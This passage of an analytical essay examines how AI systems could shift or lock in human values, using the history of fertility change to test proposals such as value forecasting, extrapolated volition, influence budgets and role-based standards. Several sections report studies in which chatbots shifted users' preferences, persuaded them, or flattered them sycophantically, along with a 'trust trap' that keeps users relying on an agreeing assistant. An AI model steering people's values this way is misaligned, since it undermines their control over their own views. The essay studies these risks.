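
Natural shifts and constrained real-time reward depend instead on what would have happened without the system. If the villagers would have gone on wanting large families, both objectives lead to FFF. In real cases, it is hard to establish what would have happened. Even with decades of data, demographers still disagree about how far China's births would have fallen without the one-child limit. A planner would have to answer such a question in advance.

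We also can't tell from the scores whether BBB is a good outcome. Suppose B stood for a phone service that takes up people's evenings and that they come to love after a few years. The scores could be the same, but fewer people would approve of the plan.

### When stable deeper aims are enough

One reply is that the village model describes people too crudely. Few people want six children for the sake of the number. If large and small families are both ways to achieve a more lasting aim, such as security in old age, then a system that modelled that aim would stop subsidizing births once small families served it better, without anyone having to change its reward function.

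This reply works when only constraints change. Suppose the villagers always want only security, subsidies keep the village farming, and schools or inaction turn it into a town. The top row of scores then shows security under farm conditions, and the bottom row shows security under town conditions. The 19 points for BBB and the 18 for FFF both measure security, so the only remaining question is how to weigh one generation's security against another's. The couple who went from six births to two with unchanged tastes were in this position. Given accurate information about what they were maximizing, a system would have recommended six births, then four, then two.

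Carroll and colleagues accept part of the argument. They think a change in beliefs should generally not count as a change in the reward function, and they doubt that losing the desire for breakfast after eating it should count either. They also prove that anyone who has chosen one of these objectives can rewrite it as a single fixed reward function, as long as the state includes the whole history. But this works equally well for every objective, so it does not help in choosing one.

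The system also has to discover the deeper aim. In the first period, a villager who wants a large family for security and one who simply loves a full house would answer a question about family size in the same way. Their answers would diverge once the village became a town, but a system that takes their first answers literally subsidizes births and keeps the village from becoming one. Interviewers could help by asking people for their reasons. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any method can fully recover what a person "truly" wants, because it would need either a perfect model of human error or a person with perfect knowledge and judgment.

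The reply also requires people's deeper aims to stay the same. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into passing wants, practical goals, identities and abstract values. They cite research showing that people often keep a goal while changing how they pursue it, which supports the reply. But they also argue that every layer changes, including the deepest values. Fertility research offers examples of both stability and change. Lindström and colleagues found that Western European women's broad values barely changed over twenty years while childlessness rose. China's only children, by contrast, seem to want fewer children than people born a year earlier who faced almost the same prices.

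A very broad aim may be stable only because it is vague. Rosa and Clara could agree that they want a good life with their family, but a system could not determine from this whether to subsidize births.

People's answers can change even when their values haven't. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that people's moral preferences are unstable over time, and argues that a designer has to know why an answer changed before deciding whether an AI system should follow it. Answers about ideal family size are also unstable. Nearly a third of the American women Ray and colleagues interviewed twice gave a different ideal the second time, although the average stayed the same. A system that treated each new answer as a new value would mostly be responding to noise.

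### Assistants that learn slowly

Lock-in can happen without a central planner. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Let *V* be a person's values, *M* her assistant's estimate of them, and *E* the values that would suit current conditions. In each period, the assistant's estimate moves a fraction *λ* of the way toward her values. Her values move a fraction *w* of the way toward *E*, as she learns from experience, and a fraction *α* of the way toward *M*, as she relies on an assistant that reflects her earlier values. The full model also includes neighbors and random changes.

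Tomašev and colleagues mention an aging population as one reason *E* might drift slowly. If it drifts at a steady speed *v*, and we leave out neighbors and chance, their equations imply that people's values end up trailing behind it by

(*v*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*).

Suppose the family size suited to conditions falls by 0.02 children a year and *w* is 0.1. Without assistants, people's ideals lag by 0.2 children. If *α* is 0.2 and the assistants learn slowly, with *λ* at 0.05, the lag grows to one child. If they learn ten times as fast, the lag is only 0.28, and if they never update, it keeps growing.

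Tomašev and colleagues likewise find that fixed alignment can lock values in and that a more adaptive kind reduces the risk. They also describe a "trust trap", in which people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so if both fall behind together, the user has little reason to stop using it.

The model assumes that each set of conditions has a set of values that suits it best, so any delay in values adjusting to new conditions counts as a loss. The village example has no such standard for judging values. If the first generation was right about large families, an assistant that slowed the shift away from them would have done some good.

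Beliefs can get stuck in a similar way. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proves that people and an AI system that learn from each other can become permanently confident of something false, because they count the same evidence repeatedly. In a group of about a hundred, this can happen even if people and the AI system give each other's views little more than a tenth of full weight. Villagers and their assistants could convince one another that schooling never pays. Fact-checking and AI knowledge that does not come from people counteract this effect, but the paper does not settle which is stronger.

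### Whether AI systems already shift preferences

In the formula above, *α* was an assumption. Experiments have begun to measure how much real chatbots affect what people want, though only over minutes or weeks.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the longest trial with a clear result, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Working with OpenAI, they asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal matters with an AI system, and whether they would choose to do so with a human.

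| Conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The shift probably came from what people talked about and not just from using ChatGPT every day, since the group with non-personal topics barely changed. The drop in choosing a human was statistically clear only in the personal group. The trial is also limited because more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled were not in the analysis, and because it recorded what people said they would choose, not whom they later turned to.

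The participants may also have learned something without changing their tastes. In shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who talked to a chatbot for five minutes about an emotional experience found AI systems more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. Seventy percent of them would choose an AI system next time, compared with 46 percent of people who had talked to a human stranger. Someone who always wanted a patient listener and has now found one can change her mind about chatbots without changing what she values.

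Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values more directly. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each instructed not to recommend a decision or promote any values. The rest read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. Afterward, those who had chatted put more weight on personal interests and less on their relations with others than those who had read the list. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the values questionnaire, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. This difference had almost vanished by the next task, which involved no AI.

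On a similar questionnaire, openness to change rose by 0.22 points in Southern Europe over twenty years. The two scores do not measure the same thing, but comparing them suggests a risk for any system that learns people's values by asking them. If the system asks right after a conversation, it may mistake its own influence for their lasting views.

Some effects last longer when a chatbot sets out to persuade. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats meant to change people's moral judgments still had an effect two weeks later, while neutral chats had none. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average for at least two months. Most people would welcome that change, which is the reverse of what happened to Bob, but it shows that a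 brief conversation can have lasting effects.

Repeated use also seems to change how people feel about the chatbot and about each other. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that people found a chatbot more useful and felt closer to it with each session, in every group of the experiment. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study whose main finding is stated in the title. If that effect proves large and lasting, it could reduce births by leaving people less inclined to seek each other's company, as some economists suspect phones do. This is conjecture, since neither study was about family size.

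These experiments all tested adults who had formed their values before they used a chatbot. In the village, people's wants changed because children grew up under new conditions. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the oldest children who have lived with it since birth are about four.

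## Proposals for AI systems that must serve changing values, tested on the fertility record

Researchers have proposed several ways for an AI system to serve people whose values will change. It could try to predict the new values, work out what people would want on reflection, or limit its own influence on their values. The fertility record offers a rough test of these methods, because we can ask what each would have recommended in 1900 or 1960, given what people knew then.

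### Predicting what people will value

Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, treats part of the problem as forecasting. If values are changing, a system could aim at the values it predicts people will hold. Forecasts have an advantage over most theories of ideal values because researchers can measure their errors.

The General Social Survey has asked Americans about their attitudes since 1972. Ghenis gave a language model the answers to 16 of its questions up to 2010, on subjects such as marijuana, abortion and trust in other people, and had it predict the answers for 2024. Its predictions were off by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 for repeating the 2010 figures. It usually got the direction right but underestimated the change. For example, support for legal abortion for any reason rose from 44 to 60 percent, but the model predicted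 46.

The test was easier than it looks because the model was trained on text written up to September 2021. As Ghenis acknowledges, that text may have already covered eleven of the fourteen years the model was supposed to predict.

The test of GPT-4o was cleaner because its training data ended in October 2023, before any 2024 results existed. The share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations had risen from 11 percent in 1973 to 62 percent in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69 percent for 2024, with a 90 percent range of 66 to 72, but the actual figure was 55 percent. Across 17 questions, ranges meant to contain the true answer 80 percent of the time did so only 59 percent of the time.

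The reversal may not be entirely real, because the survey had moved from face-to-face interviews to mostly online ones, and people may be franker online. But support fell in both parties, and it fell at least as much among people under 30 as in any older group, so the replacement of older people by more tolerant younger ones does not explain the drop. Ghenis leans toward treating it as noise around a long upward trend and forecasts 66 percent support in 2030 and 80 percent in 2100. Ghenis widened the forecast ranges to correct for overconfidence, but the range for 2030 still starts at 57 percent, above the latest figure. The range for 2100 is no wider than the one for 2050, even though it looks fifty years further ahead.

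### Past forecasts of family size

Trends in family size have misled forecasters in much the same way. The first three rows of the table extend a trend visible at the time, and the last two are forecasts experts actually made.

| Basis of the forecast | What it implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat birth rate in England and Wales before 1877 | Little change | Births fell sharply in every region |
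| Swedish fertility, down 1.7 children from 1900 to 1950 | Another 1.7 by 2000 | It fell by 0.7 |
| Ideal of 1.7 children among young women in German-speaking countries in 2001 | Ideals well below two | No sign by 2012 of a fall below 1.9 |
| United Nations forecast in the mid-2000s for countries below 1.3 | Recovery to 1.85 | South Korea, one of them, was at 0.72 in 2023 |
| Collins and Page's genetic model of 2018 | Rising American fertility | It kept falling, to 1.57 in 2025 |

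A forecaster of values in 1900 would have had even less evidence, because there were no surveys of wanted family size. Where surveys exist, stated ideals have sometimes been easier to predict than births. Someone who predicted in 1980 that the ideal in Europe would stay at about two children would have been right for three decades, while births per woman in many countries fell well below two.

Ghenis would rather forecast what people would value under stated conditions, such as material abundance and time to deliberate, and suggests looking at the rich for clues. In the 2024 survey, 67 percent of the richest quarter of Americans saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations, compared with 43 percent of the poorest. In 1900 this approach could have produced the wrong forecast for family size. Before births began to fall in a country, better-off parents could afford more children and often had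 them. A forecaster who expected everyone to become like those parents would have predicted larger families as incomes rose.

Still, a government in 1960 that saw even a one-in-three chance of small families would have planned its schools and pensions better than one that expected women to keep having six children each. Ghenis also wants forecasts to inform democratic debate, not to override what people say they want now. That leaves open how much a predicted Clara should count against a living Rosa. Acting on a forecast can also change whether it comes true. Song Jian's projection of 3 billion Chinese helped bring about a stricter policy meant to prevent that growth, and a system that predicted small families and built schools to suit them would have helped make small families more common.

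### What people would want on reflection

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a very powerful AI system should start from what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The system would model how each living person's wishes would develop, then look for strong agreement among the results.

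The system would be less confident if a person's wishes could develop in several directions ("spread"), if they contradicted one another ("muddle"), or if she would find the result hard to recognize as her own ("distance"). Where the future depends on choices people have not yet made, the system should leave their options open. Yudkowsky also suggested that it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about one particular future, though later in the essay he described this as a rule that humanity might choose to add.

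In 1900 such a system would have found overwhelming agreement that children should live. Parents would have needed little explanation of why clean water and vaccines were useful, so the distance was short. The system could have provided both without a view on how many children people should have, and would have had no reason to adopt a population target like Song's. That is a strong point in its favor, but better child survival would still have changed family size.

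It would have struggled with family size itself. To work out what a devout couple in eighteenth-century Provence would think of withdrawal if they knew more, it would have needed a way to determine whether years of secular reading count as learning or as being led astray.

People with different starting points may also never converge. In the example based on the model by Guo and colleagues, otherwise identical women end up with either 2.5 or 1.6 children, depending on whether their grandmothers had faced a birth limit. If reflection worked like that, more reflection would never lead the two families to the same number. The system could rule out seven children but would have no grounds for choosing between 1.6 and 2.5.

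Yudkowsky accepts that different definitions of reflection may lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard, and does not mind as long as people end up somewhere good to live. This is reassuring if the choice is between 1.6 children and 2.5, but less so if one path leads to Haredi families of six and another to Clara's single child, because people on each path would have different ideas of what is good.

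Checking the predicted outcome with people alive today is not a simple solution. Yudkowsky asks whether "the past [should] have a veto over the future" and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000, where the end of slavery would please some of them and interracial marriage would disgust most. Rosa might have vetoed Clara's life in the same way. But a system allowed to overrule everyone's present objections must be very good at predicting their later views, and GPT-4o could not predict a survey answer three years ahead, though newer models may do much better. Yudkowsky warns humans not to act on a guess about a friend's deeper wishes once the friend would no longer readily agree, because people guess badly and like to meddle. The same warning applies to the officials who told couples how many children were enough.

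### Limits on how far a system may move people

Kanwal and Tran propose governing how a system changes values, rather than looking for the right ones. Their "Constructive Alignment" lets a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only within five constraints. They do not discuss fertility, so the verdicts in the table are illustrations.

| Constraint | Girls' schooling | Globo's soap operas | China's one-child limit |
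|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid setting a person's wants, goals and values against each other | Some conflict between a career and the expected family | Some conflict between the heroine's life and the viewer's | Little, because mothers still wanted more children |
| Avoid regret, judged by her later preferences | Probably passes | Probably passes | Fails for many mothers, passes for many daughters |
| Keep influence on wants within a budget | Depends on the budget | Depends on the budget | Depends on the budget |
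| Add no factual errors that shape wants | Passes | Doubtful, since the small, rich families were partly a matter of casting | No clear effect |
| Keep her options open when unsure what she wants | Passes | Mostly passes | Fails |

The influence budget is the easiest to state exactly. Let *D*ₜ be the distance at time *t* between people's average wants under the system's plan and their average wants under some baseline. The plan is admissible only if

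Σ *D*ₜ ≤ *B* and *D*ₜ ≤ *d* at every *t*,

where *B* is the total budget and *d* a cap. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on speed, but the formula limits only how far wants may be from the baseline at any one time, so a sudden jump would pass if it were small enough.

Over decades, the total budget rules out almost any lasting change. If *B* is 2 and changes are counted yearly, a program, whether a school or a fine, that permanently lowers the average ideal by 0.1 children uses up the budget in 20 years.

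The size of the change also doesn't separate good influence from bad. Average ideal family size differed by 0.1 children between urban Chinese born just before and just after the start of 1980, although the full effect of the one-child limit was probably larger. In Nigeria, an extra year of school reduced women's early births by 0.26. If their ideal family size fell by even half as much, a budget that allowed the extra year would also have allowed the measured drop in China.

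Much depends on the baseline, which can be something other than inaction. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing path contains serious harm, such as discrimination. For example, if a village kept a girl out of school in 1960, her baseline would be a life without school, and every lesson would use up some of the budget.

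Of the five constraints, the one about keeping options open best separates schooling from the birth limit, but it is also the only one for which Kanwal and Tran give no formal condition. They present the framework as a starting point whose constraints others may replace, and they think requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence. Even in this form, the framework would have been useful in 1980, because it would have required planners to ask how the limit would change what the next generation wanted, an effect Song's equations left out.

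### How the change comes about

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how the change happened, not on whether the new values are better. She proposes looking mainly at how far people directed the change in their own values and whether they could have stopped or redirected it.

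Ammann illustrates the idea with three people who come to love jazz. The first suspects he is missing something and goes to concerts until he hears it. The second joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. The third comes to love it through a video recommender that serves a company's interests. Ammann leaves this case between the other two.

Globo's viewers resemble the third person. They could stop watching, but they were not looking for a new idea of the family. Schooling is hard to classify. A seven-year-old doesn't choose to go to school and often has no right to leave, but what she learns there makes her better able to question her values later, including the ones she learned at school. Ammann names education and parenting as cases the account still has to cover.

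The Chinese case exposes a bigger gap, because officials coerced the mothers, but the daughters, whom nobody coerced, were the ones whose wants changed. A test based only on a daughter's own experience could not distinguish her from a girl whose parents had freely stopped at one child. The test would also have to cover how her parents came to have one child. It is not obvious how many generations back it should go, since nobody chooses the conditions they are born into.

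Ammann's view is appealing largely because it counts preventing change as a possible harm. In the invented village where an AI system subsidized births forever, nobody complained, but Ammann could still object that the villagers never had the chance to come to want something else.

Ammann also describes a less obvious way to block change, which is to turn a value into a number. Grade averages draw students' and teachers' attention toward whatever grades measure and away from qualities such as curiosity, and people don't correct for the absence of something they have stopped noticing. An AI system would pursue such a number more thoroughly than people do. From 1991, local Chinese officials' careers depended on population targets, which did not measure whether a couple wanted a brother for their daughter. A system that aimed at ideal family size would have a kinder target but could take just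 as little account of why a woman answered "two".

### Agreed standards for each role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that AI systems should be aligned with preferences at all. They argue that people build their preferences out of reasons and values, and that a single reward function often cannot represent those preferences. They want each AI system to follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. There would be many systems with different jobs, rather than one powerful system that serves humanity's combined preferences.

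This would have avoided some of the hardest questions in 1960. An assistant in a family planning clinic could have explained the available methods, helped with side effects and kept a woman's visit private without deciding whether she should have two children or six. A tutor could have taught her daughter to read. Neither would have needed to forecast the daughter's wishes or had a mandate to steer the birth rate.

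But people can agree on bad standards. In England in 1877, a jury convicted Bradlaugh and Besant for selling a pamphlet on contraception, and an assistant that followed the accepted standards would have told a worried wife nothing about the subject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that nobody had asked wives to help set those standards. That is a good reply, but it replaces the standards people actually accept with those they would accept in a fair negotiation, and someone has to guess what those are. People not yet born cannot take part, so someone must also decide when to negotiate again.

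Role standards can also miss side effects that fall outside everyone's job. Globo's writers did what viewers and the network expected, and family size was not part of anyone's role. Many AI assistants could change what people want in the same way, even if each one behaved well in its role.

### Lock-in through many small influences

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes how such influence could reinforce itself. Future language models will learn from people whose behavior current models have already shaped, so researchers may no longer be able to find out what people are like without AI. This effect should be stronger if a few companies supply most models, the models give similar answers and people act on their advice. A variety of models, or distrust of them, would weaken it. The long-run result is unknown, but the problem affects several of the proposals above, since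 forecasters need data on uninfluenced people and an influence budget often needs such people as a baseline.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* looked for signs of such a loop in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. The range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, but in other cases it grew over time. New versions may attract different users or tasks, so this is only weak evidence that anyone's beliefs narrowed.

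The paper also reports a simulation in which 100 artificial people repeatedly consulted an adviser they took for an expert, but which knew only what they had told it. One of the four topics was whether population decline is good for future generations. Opinions tended to converge and grow more confident, though nobody had learned anything new about the world. A small language model played both the people and the adviser, so the simulation illustrates how lock-in could happen but can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

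The model by Tomašev and colleagues allows for sudden shocks as well as slow drift. Suppose an abrupt change, such as the end of most child deaths, lowers by two the number of children that suits people's circumstances. With the same invented rates as before, and leaving out the effects of neighbors and chance, the model's equations give these gaps between the family size people want and the size that suits their new circumstances.

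| | Gap after 10 years | Gap after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| No assistants | 0.7 children | 0.1 children |
| Assistants that learn quickly | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Assistants that learn slowly | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Faster learning is therefore a partial remedy, but an assistant that adapts quickly to its user can also adapt to a passing mood. Tomašev and colleagues favor systems that are pluralistic as well as adaptive, and they warn that strong social influence can erase differences between groups. The fertility record offers some support for the value of separate groups, since the Amish and Haredim kept having large families while their neighbors did not. Separation also has drawbacks. Dutch-speaking villages in Belgium began to limit births twenty years after their French-speaking neighbors, and some couples there may have had more children than they wanted.

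### Review dates and rules that can be undone

A designer who cannot settle these questions could give an AI system short mandates, review it regularly and limit it to actions that people can undo. This requires no theory of whose values should count, and it catches mistakes that show up quickly. When Chinese villagers resisted the one-child limit, the government relaxed it for many of them within four years.

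Effects on what the next generation wants appear much more slowly. Suppose a government limits births in year 0 and reviews the rule every ten years. At the first review, no one born under the rule is an adult yet. At the second, the oldest of them are 20. If the government then repeals the rule, the last children born under it will be making decisions about having children until about year 65.

A 1987 review of China's birth limit that asked mothers how many children they wanted would have found no effect. Even in 2013, the effect on the size of the daughters' own families was not yet statistically clear. The open letter of 1980 had in effect scheduled a review for thirty years later, which would still have been too early.

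The government could repeal the limit quickly, but it could not change the fact that people had grown up without siblings. If it now tries to persuade only children to want larger families, it needs a new justification, because it is trying to change the desires of people, many of whom are content with them, and not simply undoing its earlier influence.

Reviews would work better if they included people who were children when the policy began, and if the policy started in some places before others. China's provinces happened to introduce the limit at different times, which let Guo and colleagues detect its effect on daughters. An AI system could introduce its own policies in some areas first for the same reason, if people in the other areas could accept the delay.

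Postponing some policies has effects that can't be undone later. A cautious planner in 1960 might have postponed girls' schools for ten years to see how they affected family life elsewhere. The planner could have reversed that decision at the first review in 1970, but a girl who was ten in 1960 would by then have been twenty and past school age.
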